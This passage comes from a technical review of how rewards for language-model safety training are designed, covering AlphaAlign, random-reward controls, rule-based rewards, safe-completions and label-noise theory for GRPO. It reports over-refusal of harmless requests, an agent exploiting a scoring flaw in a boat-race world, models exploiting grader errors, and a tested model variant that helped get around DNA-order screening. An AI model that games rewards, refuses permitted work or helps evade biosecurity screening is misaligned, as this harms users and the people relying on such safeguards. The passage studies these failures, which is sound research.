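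The full reward carries more than one bit because the helpfulness score is graded, but a variant called AlphaAlign-Zero uses only the safety reward, on a version of Qwen2.5-3B without instruction training. Its over-refusal rate kept falling during training, whereas the rate rose in the GRPO run that Liu and colleagues traced. This fits the earlier suspicion that the choice of prompts caused much of that rise, since about half of AlphaAlign's prompts are harmless.

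### What AlphaAlign achieved

The next table shows attack success on WildGuardTest, a test set that includes many jailbreaks, and accuracy on CoCoNot's 379 harmless prompts. Direct refusal is supervised fine-tuning on stock refusals. Circuit Breaker disrupts the model's internal activity when the model begins to produce harmful content.

| Model | Added training | Attack success (%) | Accuracy on harmless prompts (%) |
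|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | none | 31.6 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | direct refusal | 18.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Circuit Breaker | 14.0 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | AlphaAlign | 6.4 | 91.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | none | 14.0 | 88.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | direct refusal | 3.8 | 84.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Circuit Breaker | 5.5 | 93.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | AlphaAlign | 2.4 | 91.3 |
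| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 27.1 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | direct refusal | 3.6 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Circuit Breaker | 0.9 | 98.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlphaAlign | 0.3 | 93.1 |

On both 3B models, AlphaAlign reduced successful attacks and over-refusal. A model that had only become more likely to refuse could not do both. The gain on harmless prompts was small, at nine prompts out of 379. On the 7B model, accuracy fell by twelve prompts, and Circuit Breaker did better on harmless prompts while stopping nearly as many attacks.

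The 7B result is still better than the fall in accuracy suggests. If every failed attack counts as a refusal, d′ rises from about 2.4 to 4.2, so the model separates these two sets of prompts much better than before. But the sets differ in more than harm, since many of the attacks wrap a request in fiction or role play, while CoCoNot's prompts are mostly plain questions. Similarly, half the harmful prompts in AlphaAlign's training data are disguised, but apparently few of the harmless ones are. A model could therefore earn high reward by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak. Harmless requests in the same disguises would test whether the model does this, but CoCoNot is the only over-refusal benchmark among the main results.

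Some outputs do look like judgement. In one example, the prompt is a jokey request for ways to cheat in an exam, set in a fictional school contest. A model trained on another system's safety reasoning goes through a list of harm categories, marks each one "No" and complies. The AlphaAlign model writes that cheating is unethical and breaks the rules, and refuses. Zhang and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their point, so it shows that the model can respond this way but not how often it does.

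Their measure of "deep" alignment is weaker evidence. For a keyword w and a prompt x, it adds up the probability that the keyword begins at each position k near the start of the answer:

$$\text{CKAS}(w, x, N) = \sum_{k=0}^{N-m} P(w \mid x, G^{(k)})$$

where G^(k) is the first k tokens of the model's most likely answer, m is the keyword's length and N is the number of positions in the window. On 100 jailbreak prompts, AlphaAlign raised the score for words such as "illegal" and lowered it for words such as "here", which often open a compliant answer. But "illegal" is itself a surface feature. A model that called it illegal to kill a Python process would also score well, and the template already instructs the model to discuss safety before anything else.

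### The missing control

AlphaAlign's gains could come from the labels, from the template, or from training that merely makes the model more consistent in what it already tends to do. Suppose that before this training, a model given the template refuses 80% of harmful prompts and answers 90% of harmless ones. Any training that pushes it towards its most likely response will improve both figures, even if the training signal contains no information about harm.

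Training with random labels would separate these effects. A refusal would gain r_a on half the prompts and lose r_a on the other half, for an average of zero, so any remaining improvement would have to come from something other than the labels. Zhang and colleagues warn that mismatched labels could "severely compromise the model's defensive capabilities", which is plausible, but none of AlphaAlign's runs used random or wrong labels.

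### Random rewards in mathematics

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this control in mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on the 500 problems in MATH-500. The model's accuracy before training was 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers by coin flip raised it by 21.4. Without the coin-flip run, readers could easily have credited the whole 29.1 points to the correct labels.

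The effect appeared mostly in Qwen models. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under random rewards. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data cutoff.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning in Python code, which it could not run. The model wrote code in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, but the same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. An instruction in the prompt can therefore greatly improve accuracy without any training, which is a reason to be careful about AlphaAlign's template.

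Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a related objection to papers of this kind. They argue that if reinforcement learning is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat an untrained model that has been given a few worked examples, which are easy to add.

Researchers still dispute why random rewards should strengthen a useful habit. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability, in proportion to its current probability. With the common setting of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Likely tokens can therefore gain more probability, so random updates could favour whatever the model already prefers. When the researchers turned clipping off, the gains no longer appeared reliably.

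Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite in their runs, where accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary learning signal was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. They also saw gains in a strong Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the effect is not unique to Qwen.

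Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If n of the G answers to a problem are correct, the expected loss, compared with a perfect reward, is

$$E[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the formula gives 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This helps explain why strong models should lose less and train more steadily. It does not explain why they gain, because the formula measures only the useful signal that the random reward fails to provide. The formula also gives 1.75 when only two answers are correct, so Chen and colleagues need a further argument about the kinds of errors to explain why weak models do worse.

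Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Gupta and Joshi note in their survey that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the source of those figures, also tested random and inverted rewards and found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Yan, Li and colleagues located the retrieval of stored answers in layers 18 to 20 of the model. They could raise or lower its scores on contaminated tests by turning selected neurons in those layers up or down.

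Memory cannot be the whole explanation either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) reports large gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. The study used OLMo-2, whose developers have released copies saved at many points in its training. In one experiment, an earlier and a later copy trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later copy, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The difference must come from what the two copies had learned before the experiment.

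In another experiment, Mao and colleagues tested a question similar to the one about AlphaAlign's template. They replaced the maths problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. So an instruction and prior ability can sometimes produce a large improvement even when neither the questions nor the rewards contain information about the right answers.

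These gains vary between runs and over the course of training. At the most responsive point in OLMo-2's training, four of eight runs produced nearly all of the improvement, and at some later points accuracy fell on average. Clay and colleagues find that the gains also depend on the prompts. Random rewards on a narrow set of maths problems can help a model that is already good at maths, but on a broad mixture they make its output more random and weaken its abilities.

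In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi judged that the cause was still unresolved, because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. They also found that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model.

AlphaAlign used Qwen for three of its four models, and PPO also clips its updates. Its results on Llama3.2-3B-Instruct are therefore more reassuring, because Llama models of that size gained little from random rewards in mathematics. They still don't replace the random-label control, since a habit of refusing may be easier to amplify than a habit of solving equations. Even if random labels did nothing for safety, that would show only that the correct labels mattered. Researchers would still need matched prompts to find out whether those labels connected refusal to harm or to a cue.

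### Safety rules from one-bit warnings

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, April 2026), a study of software agents, includes the kind of comparison that AlphaAlign lacks. Gallego placed language models in five small grid worlds where the visible score did not reflect every danger. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it straight down gives a visible score of 45 but leaves the box stuck in a corner, and a hidden penalty reduces the true score to 35. A detour gives 43 on both scores.

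The agent plans its moves, acts, and receives a single bit after each step indicating whether it was dangerous. In each of three rounds, the model makes three attempts, reviews what happened, and writes safety rules that go into its prompt for the next round. In the box world, the rules came to include "X cells are directionally hazardous: entering from the north is dangerous", which is correct and more specific than anything in the warnings.

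With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents ended with a median of zero warnings in all five worlds. The same model with a fixed prompt and no feedback behaved unsafely in four of the five, so its prior knowledge was not enough without the warnings. Agents that reviewed only their visible scores did no better in most worlds and much worse in one, a boat race. The model's usual route there was safe, with a true score of 20, but reflecting on the visible score led it to exploit a flaw in the scoring, and the median true score fell to −10.

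Giving the model one warning bit per attempt instead of one per step led to the same final results, though sometimes a round later. Nine attempts provide at most nine bits, which is too few to specify a rule about boxes and directions, so the result strongly supports the idea that a coarse signal can draw on knowledge a model already has. But the task was much easier than recognizing harm in general. The model had to work out which of a few objects was dangerous, using warnings from a program with access to the true score.

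Gallego also tested the effect of false alarms. When half of all safe steps triggered a warning, the true score fell by 15% on average, but by 59% in the world with the subtlest danger. Gallego did not test missed dangers, which are the more worrying error in a safety monitor.

The method never changes the model's weights, so everything the agent learns is text in its prompt. The review step lets the model state a hypothesis and check it against the next attempt. Reinforcement learning on the weights has no such step, so the same binary rewards might teach a model to avoid one column of the grid rather than teach it about boxes.

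## The view that the reward should grade the answer, not the refusal

AlphaAlign rewards a model for refusing harmful prompts and answering the rest. Critics of this goal argue that refusing and complying shouldn't be the only options, because many sensitive requests have a safe, useful answer that gives the user less than they asked for. If they are right, even a model that matched every label would behave badly.

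### What a refusal label cannot express

Suppose someone asks how a virus evolves to spread more easily between people. The question is dual-use, meaning a biology student and a would-be attacker could both ask it in the same words. A model could explain mutation and natural selection as a textbook does, or it could give laboratory instructions. If the developer labels the prompt "comply", both answers earn full reward. If the label is "refuse", neither earns any reward and the student gets no help. Labelling prompts more carefully would not solve this, because the same prompt can receive either answer.

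Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, sent OpenAI's own o3, a reasoning model with refusal training, two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the blunter one in a single sentence. They blame refusal training for making the model react to the intent a prompt implies, which a user can easily disguise. One hand-picked pair cannot show how often this happens, but the surface view predicts this kind of failure.

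A reward for the content of the answer would treat both requests more alike, since the same details are about as dangerous however the user asks for them. The reward also has to measure how useful the answer is, because a refusal always passes a safety check, as in Qwen's experiment.

### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI took a step in this direction with rule-based rewards, which Mu and colleagues described in 2024. OpenAI has used them since the launch of GPT-4, according to its post *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. The method starts with a written policy that assigns each kind of request one of three responses. A hard refusal, for requests such as criminal advice, is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for people who talk of harming themselves, acknowledges the user's emotional state but gives no methods of self-harm. For everything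 else, the model should comply.

The researchers then split each response type into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user". A language model acts as the grader and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Mu and colleagues observed that language models judge narrow questions like these more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. The total reward for an answer c to a prompt p is

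$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model that scores only helpfulness. Each φ_i is the probability the grader assigns to one proposition, or to a combination such as "ideal refusal", and w_i is its weight. Each of the three response types uses 18 to 23 of these features.

To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers to every training prompt. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The policy determines their ranking. For any pair in which answer a should outrank answer b, the loss is

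$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(p,b) - R_{\text{total}}(p,a))$$

which falls to zero once a leads by at least one point. Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop.

Mu and colleagues compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size. In the next table, F1 is the harmonic mean of the two columns before it, and all three are based on human judgements. The last column gives the share of answers that Meta's classifier Llama Guard 2 rated safe when the models were given 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat.

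| Training | No disallowed content (%) | Harmless prompts not refused (%) | F1 | Safe on WildChat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 85.7 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 | 98.8 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 95.2 |

The rise in F1 from 91.7 to 97.1 comes entirely from fewer needless refusals. The model with rule-based rewards was slightly less safe than the one with human ratings, and on WildChat it failed about four times as often. F1 is also a lenient measure here, since the model with no safety training scored 95.8. Only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a refusal, and the first column seems to count answers to all 353, so failures on harmful prompts have little effect on the score.

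The human-ratings model refused too often at least partly because of the examples used to train its reward model. The first version refused every harmless prompt in the test. Only a third of the harmless training prompts had come with a refusal as an example of a bad answer, so the reward model had not learned to give refusals low scores. The researchers added more such examples and used the corrected model for the comparison. The choice of examples also mattered a great deal in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

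Rule-based rewards provide far more than one bit of information, but they still depend on first classifying whether each request should be refused. On a prompt marked for hard refusal, a response to "at least some part" of the request counts as compliance and loses reward. The method teaches a model to refuse politely and less often, but not to give a safe partial answer.

### Safe-completions

OpenAI introduced safe-completions with GPT-5 in August 2025 to teach exactly that. The training has two stages.

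In the supervised stage, a reasoning model receives a prompt and the safety policy for its topic. It reasons about the policy and chooses one of three kinds of answer: full help, high-level help without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. A judge model discards the unsafe results. The model being trained then learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompt alone.

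In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models score each final answer between 0 and 1. The safety score s is 1 if the answer follows the policy, 0 if it breaks it clearly or severely, and somewhere in between for mild or borderline violations. The helpfulness score h is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly through safe alternatives and a well-explained refusal. The reward is their product:

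$$r = h \cdot s$$

With invented scores, five answers to the question about viruses might compare as follows:

| Answer | s | h | h · s | Label "refuse" | Label "comply" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal with a reason and safe reading | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Textbook overview | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| Overview with some restricted detail | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0 | 1 |
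| Laboratory instructions | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0 | 1 |

Only multiplying the scores ranks the textbook overview highest. With multiplication, helpfulness cannot make up for a safety score of 0. Mu and colleagues used a weighted sum, so whether helpfulness can make up for a 0 depends on the fitted weights.

The product h · s can also provide a training signal when a refusal label would not. If all eight sampled answers refuse a harmful request, the product still scores refusals that offer real alternatives higher than those that only refuse.

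OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour along with the reward. The test is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than whether the user is seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The model can therefore answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of well-known methods. Intent still matters when the user states it. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even a question it would otherwise answer.

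To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. One had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training, but they shared the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data. The researchers ran both on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. A grader sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, marked each answer safe or unsafe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

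The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Its helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a full point on malicious ones. Much of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety information 2 and a refusal with concrete alternatives 3.

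GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many other ways. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also judged both pairs on 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour:

| Model | Answers rated safe (%) | Judged more helpful of the pair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87 | 30 |
| Controlled, safe-completions | 90 | 53 |
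| o3 | 85 | 32 |
| GPT-5 | 90 | 56 |

The failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A share like this can fall because a model produces more mild failures, even if the number of serious failures stays the same. The reviewers' ratings avoid this problem because they cover all the answers. In the controlled pair, the proportion rated clearly unsafe fell by 33%.

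This is good evidence that the whole method beats refusal training at a similar level of safety. It is weaker evidence for the graded reward itself, because the two controlled models also learned from different supervised examples. The comparison also doesn't show that the model understands harm better, which would have required many matched prompts like the two about fireworks. GPT-5 responded to the engineering version by withholding the figures and offering safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. This keeps the details from an attacker, but also from a technician with a legitimate reason to ask.

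### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

Safe-completions could still allow over-refusal. A courteous refusal with good alternatives can earn a high score for indirect help, and the formula does not lower that score when the prompt is harmless. Avoiding this depends on the helpfulness model detecting that a direct answer was available.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, use a different formula for each kind of prompt. A reward model gives every answer continuous scores for safety (r_s), utility (r_u) and honesty (r_o), and the reward is

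$$R = \begin{cases} r_s & \text{if the prompt is harmful} \\ \min\!\left(r_s,\; \dfrac{r_s + r_u + r_o}{3}\right) & \text{if the prompt is harmless} \end{cases}$$

An answer in the wrong format earns 0. Otherwise, the reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, utility and honesty scores. For example, a refusal of a harmless prompt that scores 1 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.7 for honesty earns the average, 0.6. A reward for safety alone would give it 1, the maximum. An answer that scores 1 for utility and honesty but 0.2 for safety averages 0.73, so it earns its safety score of 0.2.

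A refusal still earns 0.6, but GRPO compares answers only within a group. If seven answers refuse and earn 0.6 while one useful answer earns 0.9, the advantages are −0.38 and +2.65, the same as with rewards of 0 and 1. When a group contains only two reward levels, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size but keeps the order. The formula therefore discourages refusal as long as the model sometimes produces a useful answer.

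Chen and colleagues tested this reward on Qwen3-8B as part of a larger method, Beacon, which also uses a penalty to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour on harmless prompts. With neither the reward nor the penalty, the model refused 14.4% of XSTest's safe prompts. The reward alone cut this to 6.6%, the penalty alone to 7.8%, and the two together to 1.2%. So the reward helps, but the penalty helps nearly as much without grading answers. Ordinary GRPO had left the same model at 2.0%, which suggests that much of the over-refusal came from other parts of Beacon that push harder for safety.

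This design also brings back the yes-or-no decision that safe-completions was meant to avoid. Someone must label every training prompt harmful or harmless, and on a harmful prompt a flat refusal gets the same reward as safe advice. The question about viruses would again have to be labeled one or the other.

### What a finer reward costs

AlphaAlign's phrase check takes almost no compute, but a grader that judges content needs to be a capable model. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on answers they had labelled by hand, and average accuracy rose with size, from 44% to 68%, 75% and 94%. Models trained with the smaller graders also refused more harmless requests.

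Content grading also requires someone to decide what counts as harmful. If that policy is wrong, a more precise reward will train the model to follow the mistake more closely. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on a policy, and treat writing it as outside their scope. OpenAI's newer standard, whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, requires expert judgement in fields such as virology.

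A finer score also gives the grader more ways to be wrong, and GRPO can magnify small errors. Suppose eight refusals are equally good, but the grader happens to give four of them 0.80 and the other four 0.82. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are −1 and +1, and the model trains on noise. A binary reward would give all eight the same score. Graders can also make consistent errors, such as mistaking the wording of a refusal for safety, and a model can learn to exploit them.

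Another difficulty arises when every sampled answer is unsafe. In an early experiment with binary rewards, Chen and colleagues found that this happened in about half the groups of eight answers, so GRPO learned nothing from them. A graded reward does produce an update, but towards the least harmful of the eight. That may eventually lead to safe answers, or the model may end up giving answers that are less harmful but still unsafe. To avoid relying on the graded reward alone, Beacon also trains the model to imitate a safe reference answer, which raised the share of safe answers to harmful training prompts from 24% to 50%.

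### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI still grades the answer when it evaluates its models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the "safe completion rate" as its main measure on difficult conversations, and checks whether the model's response and actions break OpenAI's policies. It separately tests for needless refusals and for excessive or judgemental warnings. Its section on training says that reasoning helps the models follow OpenAI's policies, but gives no formula for the reward.

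Refusals still matter where OpenAI wants the model to give no help. OpenAI reports that in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as high-risk. The same question can therefore get different answers depending on who asks, and a model could not learn this from a reward based only on the text of the answer.

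Anthropic has described a similar goal for its Claude models. According to Yuan and colleagues, its training for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 favoured responses that were both within policy and more helpful. More recently, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but handled single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests, but they may only have made the model more likely to refuse, as system prompts mostly did in Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests.

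SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside test of a recent OpenAI model, shows how hard it can be to judge partial help. Biosecurity researchers asked the model for help getting around the safety screening of DNA orders. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of the requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio warned that such help could still transfer to dangerous sequences. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request, and the versions with full production safeguards had blocked the requests throughout. The test did not examine why the model behaved this way, so the failure may have nothing to do with safe-completion training. But a grader that looked only for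 dangerous material in the answer could have passed some of the responses that used a harmless sequence, because the danger was in the method.

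## Whether errors in safety labels are random or systematic

The three views differ mainly over what a correct reward teaches, but real rewards also contain mistakes. An annotator may mark a harmless question as harmful, or a grader may pass a dangerous answer. The damage depends on where the mistakes fall as well as how many there are. A random label error is equally likely on every example of the same true class, so it gives a model no pattern to learn. A systematic label error recurs on a recognizable kind of example, such as harmless questions containing the word "kill", and a model can learn to repeat it. (A label can also be correct but too coarse, which is a separate problem.)

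### How much random error a learner can tolerate

Suppose a classifier is learning to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and some of its training labels are wrong. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), describe the errors with two rates. Let ρ₊ be the chance that a harmful example carries the label "harmless", and ρ₋ the chance that a harmless example carries the label "harmful". They assume that errors are independent of one another, that their chance depends only on the true class, and that the two rates add up to less than 1. The discrimination index J, or Youden's index, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate:

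$$J = (1 - \rho_+) - \rho_- = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-$$

J is 1 for perfect labels, 0 for labels that carry no information and negative for labels that mislead more often than they inform.

The simplest case is uniform noise, in which both rates equal the same number η. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, prove that some losses tolerate it. Their condition is that, for any output of the classifier, the loss under one label plus the loss under the other is a constant K. With probability 1 − η the learner pays the true loss, L, and with probability η it pays K − L. If R(f) is the average true loss of classifier f, its average loss on the noisy labels is therefore

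$$R^{\eta}(f) = (1 - 2\eta)\,R(f) + \eta K$$

The last term is the same for every classifier, and 1 − 2η is positive as long as η is below one half. In that case, the classifier that does best on the noisy labels also does best on clean ones. For example, if 30% of labels are flipped, two classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 20% appear to have error rates of 32% and 38%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 6, but the order stays the same.

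A loss that counts mistakes satisfies the condition, because a yes-or-no prediction is wrong under exactly one of the two labels. A reward of 1 for whichever action is correct under the label, refusing or answering, and 0 for the other also satisfies it, because the two rewards add up to 1. Cross-entropy does not satisfy it. The proof is about averages over unlimited data, so its result holds only approximately for a finite training set.

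For unequal rates, Natarajan and colleagues correct the loss. If t is the classifier's output and y the label it sees, either +1 for harmful or −1 for harmless, the corrected loss is

$$\tilde{\ell}(t,y) = \frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y) - \rho_{y}\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_{+}-\rho_{-}}$$

Suppose every harmful example is labelled correctly but 10% of harmless ones are labelled "harmful". The formula leaves the loss unchanged for examples labelled harmful and changes it to [ℓ(t,−1) − 0.1ℓ(t,+1)]/0.9 for examples labelled harmless. A truly harmless example is labelled harmless 90% of the time and harmful 10% of the time, so its average corrected loss is exactly ℓ(t,−1), the loss under the true label.

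The corrected loss has J in its denominator, so it can vary more sharply as J approaches zero, and the learner then needs more data to average out the noise. The method also requires the two error rates, though Natarajan and colleagues tune them on held-out data in their experiments.

Without a correction, one-sided errors shift the point at which the best classifier changes its verdict. That point, in terms of the true probability of harm, becomes

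$$\frac{1/2 - \rho_{-}}{1 - \rho_{+} - \rho_{-}}$$

With the rates above, it falls from 50% to about 44%. Random false alarms can therefore cause a little over-refusal, but only on prompts whose harmfulness is uncertain.

These guarantees weaken when some kinds of examples are mislabeled more often than others. Ghosh and colleagues extend their result to this case only if every example's error rate is below 50% and some classifier achieves zero loss on clean data. If the lowest achievable loss is a small number ε, the learned classifier's loss can be as high as ε/(1 − 2η_max), where η_max is the highest error rate of any example. This bound is 5ε when η_max is 40%, and it grows without limit as η_max approaches 50%.

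Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, allow label errors to follow almost any pattern, provided that the error rates ρ₊ and ρ₋ add up to less than 1 for each example. Under this condition, annotators could mislabel one kind of harmless prompt 90% of the time. Im and Grigas prove that, in the worst case, some excess error remains in proportion to the average rate of label errors, however many noisy examples the learner sees. Removing it requires clean examples or strong assumptions about the data. They motivate their model by observing that people mislabel blurred photographs more often than sharp ones. Annotators plausibly mislabel borderline prompts more often than clear ones, too.

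### From noisy labels to noisy rewards

In reinforcement learning, a labeling error changes which of the model's own answers training reinforces. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences for GRPO. Let p be the probability that the model gives a bad answer to a certain prompt. A good answer receives a reward of 1 with probability TPR and a bad one with probability FPR, so a false positive here is a rewarded bad answer, and J is again TPR − FPR.

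The average reward in a large group of answers is

$$q = \text{TPR}\,(1-p) + \text{FPR}\,p = \text{TPR} - Jp$$

and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Good answers earn J more than bad ones on average. GRPO subtracts the mean, which leaves this gap unchanged, and divides by σ, so the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ.

The next step is to turn this gap into a change in p. Rad and colleagues write p as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where the score z is what the update adjusts. The expected change in z is −ηp(1 − p)J/σ, where η now stands for the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) appears because training needs both good and bad answers to compare. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which brings in the same factor again:

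$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive when p is strictly between 0 and 1. If J is positive, bad answers become steadily rarer and p approaches 0. If J is zero, p does not change systematically. If J is negative, training makes bad answers more common until p approaches 1.

For instance, suppose a grader rewards 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and the model currently gives equal numbers of each. The difference between those rates, J, is 0.6. The overall reward rate, q, is also 0.6, so the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is about 0.49. The advantage gap, J/σ, is therefore about 1.22, compared with 2 for a perfect grader. Training with the noisy grader moves the model in the same direction at about 61% of the speed.

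Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors delay the result without changing it as long as J is positive. The delay can grow during training, though. If the grader never rejects a good answer, p eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², but if it sometimes does, p shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. If training also penalizes the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, the end point can change too, with p settling between its extremes at a level that depends on J.

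The equation also assumes small updates and treats each prompt separately. It further assumes that all good answers are equally likely to be rewarded as one another, and that the same is true among bad answers. This excludes systematic errors in grading answers.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using 10,239 problems and eight attempts per problem. They ran each program against tests, then flipped the verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate problems before training. These are the results after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs:

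| J | Bad programs rewarded (%) | Good programs not rewarded (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 13.4 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim that noisy training ends at the same level as clean training is less certain, because every noisy run was still below the clean one when training stopped.

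The two runs with a J of 0.3 also differ, and Rad and colleagues connect the difference to the long-run speeds. But those speeds favour the grader that never rejects good programs, which did worse. The equation's prediction for early training fits the results better. If 87.2% of answers are bad, J/σ is about 1.56 for the grader whose only error is rejecting good programs and 0.68 for the one whose only error is rewarding bad ones. The model should therefore initially learn more than twice as fast with the first grader. This rough calculation treats all problems as equally hard, but it suggests that J alone does not determine even the speed of learning.

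### Answers that training never finds, and answers that crowd out others

When p is 1, the equation gives no change, however good the grader is, because GRPO reinforces only answers that the model samples. It also seldom reinforces rare answers. If a model helps with a harmless request once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain a helpful answer. Once wrong labels have taught a model to refuse a lookalike prompt nearly every time, correcting the labels may therefore not undo the refusals.

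Rad and colleagues also study competition among answers that earn the same reward. Let yᵢ be the share of good answers that are of type i. When J is positive,

$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} \propto y_i\left(y_i - \sum_j y_j^2\right)$$

Suppose a model's safe responses to a harmful prompt are 50% stock refusals, 30% refusals with an explanation and 20% safe alternatives. The sum of the squared shares is 0.38. Only stock refusals have a share above that, so their share grows while the other two shrink. In the long run, the type that was most common at the start replaces the others, unless two types were tied for most common.

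Even if every label were correct, a binary safety reward could therefore favour whichever kind of refusal, stock or explained, was more common in the model at the start. The formula covers only one prompt at a time, but prompts in a real network share parameters, so training on one prompt can change which kind of answer ends up most common on another.

### The same fifty errors in two arrangements

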